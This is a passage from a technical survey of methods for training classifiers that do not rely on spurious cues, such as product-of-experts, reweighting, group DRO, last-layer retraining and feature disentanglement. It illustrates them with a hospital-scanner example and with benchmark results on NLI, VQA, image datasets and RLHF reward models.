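In the scanner example, an untrained main model gives every scan a 50% chance of disease. The combined prediction for a diseased scan with a tag is already 90%, so its loss is 0.11. For a diseased scan without a tag, the combined prediction is 10% and the loss is 2.30.

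### How the gradient changes

Ordinary training raises the logit of the correct label in proportion to 1 − m(y | x), the main model's error. Product-of-experts training replaces this with 1 − c(y), the error of the two models' combined prediction, so an example that the bias-only model already predicts well barely changes the main model.

The table gives the pulls at the start of training for the scanner example, where both features have a weight of zero.

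| Pull | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 900 aligned scans, towards the tag | 450 | 90 |
| 100 conflicting scans, away from the tag | 50 | 90 |
| Net pull towards the tag | 400 | 0 |
| Net pull towards the lesion | 300 | 108 |

The tag no longer has any net effect on the main model's training. The lesion still does, but its effect is about a third as strong, so the model learns more slowly. When training converges, the lesion multiplies the odds of disease by 4 and the tag leaves them unchanged.

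The method also works on a main model that already relies on the tag. Suppose the model has learned to multiply the odds by 9 when it detects one. The combined odds are then 81, so the aligned scans have almost no error left. They push the model toward relying on the tag with 11 units, while the conflicting scans push it away with 99.

He and colleagues rewrite the loss to show what it adds to ordinary training:

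loss = −log m(y | x) + log Σ_k p(k | b) m(k | x) + constant

The second term is large when both models assign high probability to the same labels, so it penalizes the main model for repeating the bias-only model's prediction. If the bias-only model gives the correct label probability 1, the two terms cancel and the example has no effect on the main model. If it gives every label the same probability, the example has the same effect as in ordinary training. When a cue predicts every training label perfectly, the main model learns nothing, and the only remedy is more varied data.

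### Residual fitting

He and colleagues arrived at this method independently and called it residual fitting. They add the scores of the two models instead of multiplying their probabilities, but the softmax function turns a sum of scores into a product of probabilities, so the loss is the same. Their models learned more slowly, so the researchers trained BERT for 8 epochs instead of 4, and smaller networks for 80 instead of 30.

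One test of residual fitting put a label word such as "entailment" in front of every SNLI hypothesis. In training, the word gave the true label with a chosen probability and was otherwise random. In testing, it was always random. When the probability was 0.9, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while models trained by residual fitting lost at most about 5. The bias-only model was a hypothesis-only classifier, so the researchers did not have to specify which word was the cue.

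A simpler method deletes every example that the bias-only model gets right. In the scanner example, this would leave only the 100 conflicting scans, where the tag always points to the wrong label. A model trained on them would learn to predict health from the tag.

He et al. found a similar result using hand-built overlap features as the cue. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 84.5% after ordinary training, 81.7% after residual fitting and 51.7% after deletion. The table gives F1 scores on the part of HANS where the hypothesis reorders words from the premise.

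| Training | Pairs with entailment | Pairs without entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.2 | 7.8 |
| Residual fitting | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Deletion | 10.0 | 66.0 |

After deletion, the model almost never predicted entailment. It had learned to use word overlap in the opposite direction.

### Learned-mixin and its entropy penalty

The plain product gives the cue the same weight on every example, even when the rest of the input shows how reliable the cue is. Clark and colleagues' answer is the learned-mixin, which lets the main model set the weight α for each example:

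c(y) ∝ m(y | x) × p(y | b)^α(x), with α(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h(x)))

Here h(x) is the main model's last hidden layer and w is a vector learned in training. The formula keeps α positive, so the model cannot reverse the bias-only model's prediction.

The weakness of this variant is that the training loss may not determine α. Suppose α is the same for all scans. The combined odds need a factor of 9 for the tag, of which the bias-only model supplies 9^α and the main model supplies the remaining 9^(1−α). The main model ignores the tag if α = 1 and relies on it as much as an ordinary model would if α = 0, but the loss is the same in both cases. Clark and colleagues found that α sometimes fell close to zero.

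They therefore added a penalty on the entropy of the bias-only model's weighted prediction:

penalty = λ × H(softmax(α(x) × log p(y | b)))

Entropy, H, is highest when all labels are equally likely, as they are at α = 0, so the penalty keeps α away from zero. A strong penalty also favours values above the correct one, α = 1, because entropy keeps falling as α grows. In the scanner example it is 0.69 at α = 0, 0.33 at α = 1 and 0.07 at α = 2. At α = 2 the main model's own factor for the tag is 1/9, and the model classifies a scan with both tag and lesion as healthy. An overconfident bias-only model leads to the same error. Decisions depend only on the lesion as long as α is between 0.37 and 1.63.

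### Three synthetic cues

Clark and colleagues first tested these methods on MNLI with artificial tokens added to the hypothesis. The bias-only model received only the first token.

- "Indicator": the token matches the label in 80% of examples.
- "Excluder": the token matches the label in only 3% of examples, so it usually rules one label out.
- "Dependent": this is the two-token cue described earlier, whose first token matches the label 90% of the time in four fifths of the examples and is random in the rest.

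The main model was a recurrent network that compares the words of the two sentences. Each cell gives the model's accuracy in percent with the first token randomised and, in brackets, with the token as in training. "Reweighting" multiplies each example's loss by 1 − p(y | b), where y is the correct label. The last row shows a model trained on randomised tokens.

| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
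|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 (86.5) | 68.1 (83.6) | 63.2 (87.9) |
| Reweighting | 75.4 (82.7) | 70.4 (83.3) | 69.8 (85.5) |
| Product of experts | 76.3 (81.3) | 77.3 (80.4) | 71.9 (85.0) |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 (81.4) | 77.8 (78.9) | 75.8 (77.7) |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 76.8 (77.7) | 77.9 (78.6) | 75.8 (76.7) |
| Randomised tokens | 78.9 (78.9) | 78.9 (78.9) | 78.9 (78.9) |

The gap between the two figures in a cell shows how much the model still gains from the cue. For the plain product on Dependent, the gap is 13 points. When the cue is reliable, the label it indicates is 18 times as likely as either of the others. The bias-only model averages over reliable and random cases and estimates this ratio at about 7.4, so training pushes the main model to learn the missing factor of 2.4. When the cue is random, the main model over-corrects by favoring the other two labels.

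The learned-mixin avoids this. It set α to 0.00 when the cue was random and to an average of 1.91 when it was reliable. The main model's average probability for the label indicated by a random cue was then 34.5%, close to the unbiased 33%.

Reweighting did poorly on Excluder because the bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights are nearly equal. Clark and colleagues consider this a general weakness of reweighting, which requires at least a few examples that the cue does not help solve. The choice of weights also matters, because the 3% of examples where the token matches the label get about twice the weight of the others under 1 − p(y | b), but 16 times under 1 / p(y | b), which would be enough to balance the labels.

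### Results on real tasks

Clark and colleagues then used the bias-only models they had built for question types, word overlap, sentence similarity and named entities. The figures in brackets are again for in-distribution data, which were not available for VQA-CP. SQuAD scores are F1, which here measures how many words the predicted answer shares with the correct one. TriviaQA scores are the percentage of exactly correct answers.

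| Training | VQA-CP | HANS, BERT | HANS, recurrent network | SQuAD with added sentences | TriviaQA, places held out | TriviaQA, people held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.18 | 62.40 (84.24) | 50.58 (78.73) | 42.54 (80.61) | 41.23 (59.27) | 39.69 (55.26) |
| Reweighting | 40.06 | 69.19 (83.54) | 52.85 (77.03) | 41.55 (80.59) | 40.14 (59.18) | 39.96 (55.38) |
| Product of experts | 39.93 | 67.92 (82.97) | 53.69 (76.63) | 47.17 (78.63) | 44.42 (60.02) | 40.58 (55.20) |
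| Learned-mixin | 48.69 | 64.00 (84.29) | 51.65 (78.05) | 42.25 (80.39) | 41.15 (61.64) | 41.31 (56.08) |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 52.05 | 66.15 (83.97) | 53.35 (74.50) | 51.84 (75.94) | 47.77 (57.74) | 44.37 (54.83) |

On VQA-CP the plain product hardly helped, while the learned-mixin gained more than nine points. Two earlier methods, which used an adversary to remove information about the question, had reached only 41.17% and 42.33%. The question type is a much more reliable cue for some questions than for others. Most questions that begin "Is this a" have the answer "no", and for "Is this a black bear?" the model gave the cue a weight of 4.65. For "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" makes no sense, the weight was 0.00.

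The order was different on HANS, where simple reweighting did best with BERT and the learned-mixin gained least. Results with BERT varied widely between runs, and Clark and colleagues speculate that combining models may add to the instability.

On SQuAD, the learned-mixin without its penalty did nothing, because the average weight it gave the bias-only model fell to 0.13. With the penalty, the average rose to 5.16, probably because the bias-only model was so weak that large weights did little harm. The SQuAD scores in the table come from training against the bias-only model that ignored pronouns and numbers. With the more general version, the product scored 44.41 and the learned-mixin with penalty scored 48.30.

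The penalty may succeed partly because it trains the model to avoid the answers the cue predicts. In VQA-CP, the most common training answers to a question type are often rare in the test data, so a model that avoids them will score well even if it uses the image no better than before. Only a test set in which the cue is uninformative, as in the synthetic experiments, can distinguish this effect from better use of the image.

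### Weighting the loss

Several methods leave the main model's predictions alone and only change how much each example counts. In debiased focal loss, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, introduced an exponent γ to control how sharply the weight falls as the bias-only model does better:

loss = −(1 − p(y | b))^γ × log m(y | x)

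With γ = 0 the focal loss is ordinary training, and with γ = 1 it is Clark and colleagues' reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 by default. Over four runs on HANS, BERT averaged 61.9% after ordinary training, 66.3% with the product of experts and 69.3% with the focal loss. On FEVER-Symmetric, the product of experts did better than the focal loss, with 66.3% compared with 64.0%, and ordinary training reached 56.5%.

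A high exponent can overcorrect when the cue is strong. In the scanner example, γ = 1 gives aligned scans a weight of 0.1 and conflicting scans a weight of 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 90. With γ = 2, the totals are 9 and 81, so the conflicting scans dominate and the model learns that a tag means health. Word overlap in MNLI is a weaker cue than the tag, which may be why higher exponents worked there.

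Inverse-probability weighting uses 1 / p(y | b) instead. It comes from causal statistics, where researchers weight people by the inverse of their probability of receiving a treatment. In the scanner example this balances the two groups but, as before, leaves the 1,000 scans with the information of about 360. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, applied it to images with a cap on the largest weight:

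weight = min(1 / p(y | b), maximum)

Without a cap on the weights, an example could dominate training if the bias-only model gave its correct label almost no probability. On coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting examples, a maximum weight of 200 worked best, which is close to the ratio of aligned to conflicting examples. Multiplying each example's loss by its weight often worked better than sampling examples in proportion to their weights, because sampling repeats a few examples and leaves others out.

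Do and colleagues also found that training was slow, because the aligned examples make up most of the data and have tiny weights. They solved this by starting with equal weights and gradually moving to the final ones.

Do and colleagues trained the bias-only model briefly on whole images, without giving it the cue, using a loss that favours easy examples. When the bias-only model trained for too long, it also learned the signal, and the main model did worse on conflicting examples. On the coloured digits, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6%. In a version of CelebA with 0.5% conflicting examples, it rose from 77.4% to 87.5%, but with 5% conflicting examples the gain was only about one point.

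Researchers use the names of these methods loosely. Despite its title, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) never multiplies two models' predictions. It weights each example by 1 / confidence^1.5, where confidence is the highest probability that a hypothesis-only model gives to any label, right or wrong. A confident mistake therefore lowers an example's weight as much as a confident success, even though the mistake marks a conflicting example. In the scanner example, the tag-only model is 90% confident on every scan, so the weights would all be equal and have no effect. On SNLI, the weighting lowered accuracy from 89.30% to 89.10% and agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%. Mathew's comparison of different exponents is a simulation, so it is not evidence that 1.5 is the best choice.

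### Several cues at once

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues handle datasets with more than one known cue by multiplying the main model's probabilities by those of several bias-only models. They tried this on MNLI with a hypothesis-only model and an overlap model. When trained against the hypothesis-only model alone, BERT scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly lower than with ordinary training. Training against both raised HANS accuracy to 68.0% and accuracy on the hard subset of MNLI from 77.6% to 78.6%.

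The product assumes that the cues are independent of each other given the label. If the scanner tag and the patient's ward carried some of the same information, two separate bias-only models would count it twice, and the main model would learn to compensate.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also train the bias-only and main models at the same time. When the two models share an encoder, the researchers stop the bias-only model's loss from updating the encoder, which would otherwise learn to represent the cue better.

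### Confidence regularisation

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, wanted to keep the accuracy that other methods lose on in-distribution data. Their method, confidence regularisation, lets the main model learn from aligned examples but asks it to be less certain about them. They first train an ordinary model, the teacher. They then soften its probabilities t(k | x) with an exponent that depends on the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, β = p(y | b):

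target(k) ∝ t(k | x)^(1 − β)

The target is the teacher's own prediction at β = 0 and approaches equal probability for all labels as β approaches 1. The main model, which has the same architecture as the teacher, learns to reproduce these targets. The method has no settings to tune.

The table compares BERT models over five runs, with word overlap as the cue.

| Training | HANS |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.1 ± 1.1 |
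| Learned-mixin | 64.9 ± 2.4 |
| Product of experts | 69.2 ± 2.6 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 ± 1.2 |

With confidence regularisation, accuracy on the MNLI development set stayed at 84.3%. The product of experts lost 1.6 points on the test set. Confidence regularisation also improved calibration, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points. But when the cue was in the hypothesis alone, the product of experts scored higher on the hard subset, with 79.8% compared with 78.3% for confidence regularisation.

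Training on the teacher's unsoftened predictions raised HANS accuracy to 64.4% by itself, so the bias-only model accounts for only part of the gain.

The method depends on the teacher being accurate on conflicting examples. Suppose the teacher in the scanner example outputs the full posterior. It gives a healthy scan with both a tag and a lesion a 97% chance of disease, and because β is only 0.1 there, the target falls only to 96%. Averaged over all scans, the targets are 57% disease for scans with a tag but no lesion and 43% for scans with a lesion but no tag. The main model would be less confident than before, but its predictions would still follow the tag. A teacher that had memorised the correct labels would give better targets.

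Too many aligned examples are also a problem. Utama and colleagues tested confidence regularisation on recognising duplicate questions from Quora, where the cue is word overlap. The bias-only model was right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of the pairs, so most targets were close to an even split between the two labels. On test pairs that shared most of their words but were not duplicates, accuracy rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Product of experts raised it to 49.9%, but reduced accuracy on true duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%, compared with 91.0% under confidence regularisation.

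### Why in-distribution accuracy falls

Some of the loss is unavoidable, like the ten points that a model gives up at the first hospital by ignoring the tag.

The rest comes from the main model having less to learn from. Clark and colleagues point out that it learns little from examples the bias-only model already solves, which effectively shrinks the training set. Utama and colleagues traced most of the product's loss of accuracy on MNLI to these examples. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored that accuracy but also brought back the failures on HANS.

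How much accuracy the main model loses depends on how capable it is. On SNLI, BERT fell from 90.5% to 90.1% with the product and to 89.6% with the focal loss. InferSent, an older sentence encoder, fell from 84.2% to 80.4% and 73.5% respectively. The drop also depends on the bias-only model. He et al. used a bag-of-words classifier, which learns part of the signal. When the main model also ignored word order, its accuracy on MNLI dropped from 72.2% to 56.3%, because there was little left that it could learn. BERT lost only 2.4 points with the same bias-only model.

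Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, object that the main model may reach the same answer as the bias-only model in a different way, in which case there is no reason to ignore the example. They measure how similar the two models are in the words they rely on and include this similarity in the product-of-experts loss. In their experiments on NLI and fact-checking, this improved accuracy on shifted data and maintained it on in-distribution data.

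### Tuning on the test set

The entropy penalty needs a strength λ, but none of the datasets had development data with a suitable shift, so Clark and colleagues followed earlier work and chose λ on the test set, which they call an important caveat. The chosen values ranged from 0.005 to 2, so someone without shifted data to tune on could easily pick a bad one. The product, the reweighting and the learned-mixin without a penalty had no setting to tune, so the comparison favours the penalised version.

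Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' results show how much tuning can raise accuracy on HANS. Their focal loss averaged 69.3% with the default exponent. To match Clark and colleagues' procedure, they also tried five exponents on HANS itself. The best, γ = 3, reached 72.0%, but its accuracy on MNLI was 1.2 points lower.

They also tuned when testing SNLI-trained models on other NLI datasets, this time using each dataset's development data. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.8 points on all ten datasets whose cues differed from SNLI's. It stayed the same or fell slightly on MNLI, which has similar cues. Someone who can collect a small labelled sample from the setting where the classifier will be used could tune on it in the same way.

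### Choosing a variant

The plain product is a sensible starting point when the cue is known and roughly independent of the signal given the label, as with the scanner tag. It has no settings to tune, but it needs a calibrated bias-only model. Inverse-probability weights would also work for the tag if the hospital has enough scans whose tag conflicts with the label, and they are easier to add to existing training code.

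The learned-mixin is better suited to cues whose reliability varies from example to example, as with question types. However, its penalty cannot be set soundly without shifted development data, and without the penalty the method may have no effect. Checking the average α after training is useful because a value near zero means that the main model has kept the cue.

Confidence regularisation suits a user who must keep in-distribution accuracy and has a capable teacher model and many examples without a strong cue. The focal loss performed well on HANS, but a large exponent is risky if the cue predicts most labels.

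### Recent uses in reward models

Much of the recent work applies these ideas to reward models, which learn from human choices to score a language model's responses. People often prefer longer responses, so length becomes a spurious cue. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) combined a 7-billion-parameter main reward model and a 560-million-parameter bias-only model in a product and trained them together. They added random noise to the bias-only model's input to disrupt the meaning of the text, hoping the model would learn little besides length. They then used only the main model to score responses when training the language model.

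Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested this method on reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, with mixed results. For each problem, the reward model picked the best of 16 solutions. With solutions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Shen and colleagues' product raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 59.2%. With solutions from two smaller models, it lowered accuracy by 1.9 and 0.9 points. CoLD reached 61.5% with Llama 3 and improved slightly on ordinary training with the other two. CoLD also trains a bias-only model jointly with the main one, but after training it subtracts that model's estimate and a direct length penalty from the score.

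*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) keeps the bias-only model but drops the product. It alternates between training the two models every few steps, and penalises any correlation between the main model's scores and the scores the bias-only model predicts from length.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, also applied weighting to reward models that judge answers to questions about images. A reward model that never received the image was almost as accurate in-distribution as one that did. They used this text-only model to find examples where the text alone misleads, and gave those examples more weight while training an 8-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% across six pairings of a training dataset with a test dataset from a different source.

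The weights don't have to come from a bias-only model. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) weighted each pair of responses by its measured effect on the model's benchmark losses. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this raised accuracy by 14.2 points on test pairs where style favors the wrong response, without lowering overall accuracy. The same weights also worked for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters.

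## Methods that work without a bias-only model

The main use of a bias-only model is to find the conflicting examples. A hospital that has recorded which scans carry a tag can find them without one by sorting the scans into four groups by label and tag: two aligned groups of 450 scans each and two conflicting groups of 50 each. Some methods train on these groups directly. Others infer the groups, change the classifier's internal representation, or correct its predictions after training.

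### Balancing the groups

The hospital can balance the groups by keeping 50 scans from each group and discarding the other 800, or by giving each conflicting scan nine times the weight. Either way, p(y | b) equals p(y), so the two cancel in the formula for the signal part and the full posterior depends only on the lesion. Inverse-probability weighting does the same with weights from a model.

*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes a simpler option, balancing only the labels, which requires no record of the cue. This can help if the conflicting examples mostly have the rarer label. It would do nothing for the scanner data, where half the scans already show disease.

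How the labels are balanced also matters. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) compared discarding examples of the common label, sampling the rare label more often and weighting the rare label's loss more heavily. On CelebA, discarding examples worked best, while weighting gave very poor worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, which is much smaller, discarding examples can do substantial harm.

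### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average training loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

loss = max over groups g of (average loss on the examples in g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of the groups with the highest loss, then updates the model on the weighted loss.

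In the scanner example, the full posterior has a loss of 0.10 on each aligned group and 1.67 on each conflicting one. The lesion-only posterior has a loss of 0.50 on all four groups. No model has a lower worst-group loss, because the worst group's loss is at least the average over the four groups, and the lesion-only posterior minimises that average. Group DRO therefore produces the same model as dividing out the tag.

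Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks trained in the usual way fit every training example, so the loss is close to zero in all groups and minimizing the largest group loss changes very little. Group DRO worked well only when they prevented a perfect fit, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives their worst-group test accuracy in percent.

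| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse, because a network that cannot fit every example fails first on the smallest groups. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only one to three points below that of ordinary training. On MNLI, early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, but a stronger weight penalty did not help.

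Models also generalise less well on small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a setting to tune. In the scanner example, this term would be three times as large for the conflicting groups as for the aligned ones.

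Group labels do not protect against changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the smallest Waterbirds group between training and test, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network trained in the ordinary way often learns both the cue and the signal, and the fault lies in how its last layer combines them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses this in a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

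1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common.

*Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies for DFR of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. DFR needs cue labels only for the small dataset, and fitting one linear layer takes little computation.

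Other researchers had reported gains from retraining a network's last layer even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original training data, which was hard to explain. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the network's features collapse towards the average of each class during training, but they found no strong evidence of this even after training for three times the usual number of steps. They then varied the balance of both datasets while keeping their sizes fixed. Retraining tended to help only if the retraining data were better balanced than the original data, and it did harm if they were worse balanced.

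Hill and colleagues also explain why automatic feature reweighting works, a variant that needs no cue labels to fit the layer. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct label. This indirectly balances the groups by giving more weight to examples that the network gets wrong. If the hospital's network used only the tag, p would be 0.9 on aligned scans and 0.1 on conflicting ones, and a γ of 2.75 would give the conflicting scans the ninefold weight they need.

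A new last layer can only use the features that reach it, and Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) observed in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes in earlier layers. They selected features from all layers for the new classifier, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

A shortage of conflicting examples is a more serious obstacle. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and DFR on small image datasets in which the cue was as strong in the validation data as in training. Tuning was unreliable because the validation data had so few conflicting examples. Methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. Counterfactual knowledge distillation,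 which adds altered images to the training data to break the correlation, was the most consistent. However, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a model that was already biased, whereas it is usually applied from the start of training.

### Upweighting the first model's errors

When cue labels are unavailable, the training examples that an ordinary model misclassifies can stand in for the conflicting group. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) first trains a network for a limited number of steps and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a new network on data in which each of these examples appears λ times. If the first network trains for too long, it may fit every example, leaving no errors to collect.

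In the scanner example, the first model classifies every tagged scan as diseased, so its errors are exactly the 100 conflicting scans. After upweighting these scans by a factor of λ, the tag multiplies the odds of disease by 9/λ. A λ of 9 balances the groups, and with any value between 2.25 and 36, the lesion determines every decision. Above 36, the model would classify tagged scans as healthy and untagged scans as diseased.

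On average across four datasets, JTT improved worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ordinary training and closed 75% of the gap to group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. In the paper's experiments, JTT still needed a validation set with cue labels to choose λ and the number of steps.

JTT goes wrong when the first model's errors come from wrong labels. Suppose the hospital's records give the wrong label for 5% of scans, regardless of tag. The first model's predictions differ from the recorded labels on 140 scans, and 45 of those are aligned scans with a wrong label. With λ = 9, mislabelled scans carry 19% of the weight in the second round of training instead of 5%. The second model may memorise the wrong labels or make less confident predictions from the lesion.

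Label noise is a practical concern because Waterbirds contains wrong labels, as Hill and colleagues note. Zhao and Zhang found that JTT assigned many examples from common groups to the smallest one. They did not separate label noise from other causes, such as images that are hard to classify.

### Inferring the groups

A finer-grained approach is to guess the cue for every example and then apply a method designed for known groups. Spread Spurious Attribute trains a model on a few cue labels, uses it to predict the rest, and then applies group DRO. Delzer and Bender instead clustered heatmaps of the regions that influenced each decision, but the clusters were unreliable when features were complex or conflicting examples were very rare.

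Zhao and Zhang's method uses no cue labels, even for tuning. They train a network on a random 10% of the data, which encourages it to rely on the cue. For each class, they keep the half of the examples on which this network is most confident, since the cue conflicts with the label in few of them, and train another network on that half. They can repeat this step to strengthen the reliance on the cue. They then use the final network's prediction as the cue label and combine it with the true label to assign each example to a group.

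DFR with these inferred groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.5% on Waterbirds and 85.9% on CelebA, 1.4 and 2.4 points below DFR with true groups. Zhao and Zhang also developed FG-CCDB, their own weighting for the inferred groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent from their comparison, with average accuracy in brackets. The second column follows *ProME* (2026), which sorts methods by how they use cue labels. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a cue for toxicity.

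| Method | Use of cue labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6 (97.3) | 47.2 (95.6) | 66.7 (81.6) |
| Group DRO | Training | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 73.7 (84.2) |
| DFR | Fitting the last layer | 92.9 (94.2) | 88.3 (91.3) | 70.1 (87.2) |
| JTT | Tuning only | 86.0 (93.6) | 81.1 (88.0) | 64.3 (83.3) |
| FG-CCDB | None | 90.6 (92.5) | 89.2 (89.7) | 78.5 (87.0) |

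Gaps of one or two points in such tables are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Ordinary training on Waterbirds scores 72.6% here but scored 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Researchers also tend to copy results instead of rerunning the methods. For example, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) took its Waterbirds and CelebA results for group DRO, JTT and DFR from earlier papers. CivilComments also exists in two versions with different groups, which may be why JTT scores below ordinary training here although the paper that introduced it reported an improvement.

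FG-CCDB's very strong weights may also contribute to its results. In the scanner example, its formula gives a conflicting scan 81 times the weight of an aligned one, although a factor of 9 would balance the groups. With these weights, a perfectly fitted model would treat the tag as evidence of health. Zhao and Zhang argue that equal total weights are not enough because common groups are more diverse, and they credit the strong weights for the high score on CivilComments.

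Inferred groups are most useful when there are several cues. UrbanCars, a set of car images, has two cues, the background and a nearby object. When both were unusual for the type of car, accuracy fell by 69.2 points with ordinary training, 40.1 with JTT, 16.4 with group DRO and 4.9 with FG-CCDB. But the method depends on a network that overfits to the cue. Zhao and Zhang warn that this signal may be weak when only one group is rare, as in CelebA.

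### Splitting the representation

Someone who can change the network's internal representation can try to store the signal and the cue separately. In Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, an encoder turns each image into four numbers. Two of them, z₁, predict the diagnosis and the other two, z₂, predict the cue. The training loss is

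loss = classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two halves depend on each other. If the split succeeds, the classifier on z₁ estimates p(y | g) directly, with no need for division.

Müller and Berens compared three choices of D. The first, distance correlation, is zero only if the halves are independent. The second, MINE, trains another network to estimate the mutual information between the halves. The third, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares their distributions. They also tested an adversarial method, which uses a single representation and trains it to make the cue harder for a classifier to predict from it. They tried sampling the rare combinations of label and cue more often, alone and with each of these methods.

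They used three tasks, and in each the cue matched the label in 95% of training images:

- recognising digits, with the thickness of the writing as the cue
- finding fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue
- finding drusen, deposits under the retina, on eye scans, with an artificial noise filter as the cue

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUC over five training runs, on test sets with the correlation reversed. "Sex readable" is how often a simple classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from z₁, or from the single representation in the adversarial method. The ideal is 50%. The last column is the time until training on the X-rays converged.

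| Method | X-rays, AUC | Eye scans, AUC | Sex readable | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.15 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.09 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.05 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 54% | 3 |
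| MINE | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 52% | 52 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 60% | 1 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone was about as accurate as the best of the more complicated methods, but it left the patient's sex partly readable from the representation, which matters if someone later reuses it. On the eye scans, the added penalty also improved the diagnosis. Distance correlation with rebalancing was the best compromise overall, since MINE took far longer to train (more than eight hours on the digits, compared with three minutes).

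Distance correlation may have needed rebalancing because a penalty on overall dependence penalizes even a correct split while cue and label are correlated, as in the scanner example. But MINE did well without rebalancing, so this cannot be the whole explanation. MMD has a different weakness, since it does not penalize two halves with the same distribution, even if they contain the same information.

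On the digits, no method did much better than ordinary training until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of training images. At 98%, the best methods raised AUC by 25 to 30 points. The benchmark covers only one known cue at a time, and Müller and Berens caution that removing one cue may lead a model to rely on another. Their halves hold only two numbers each, which may be too few for more complex tasks.

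### Erasing the cue linearly

A hospital with a finished model can try to remove the cue from one of its layers. Delzer and Bender describe a method called projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC). It finds the direction v in which the representation changes when the cue is present, then replaces each representation h with

h′ = h − v (v · (h − r)),

where v has length 1 and r is the average representation of examples without the cue. Every example then has the same value along v.

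The direction to erase must come from examples of a single class. Suppose the layer holds a 1 or 0 for the tag and a 1 or 0 for the lesion. Across all scans, tagged scans average 1 higher than untagged ones on the tag and 0.48 higher on the lesion, so erasing that direction would also remove part of the lesion signal. Among diseased scans alone, tagged and untagged scans differ only in the tag.

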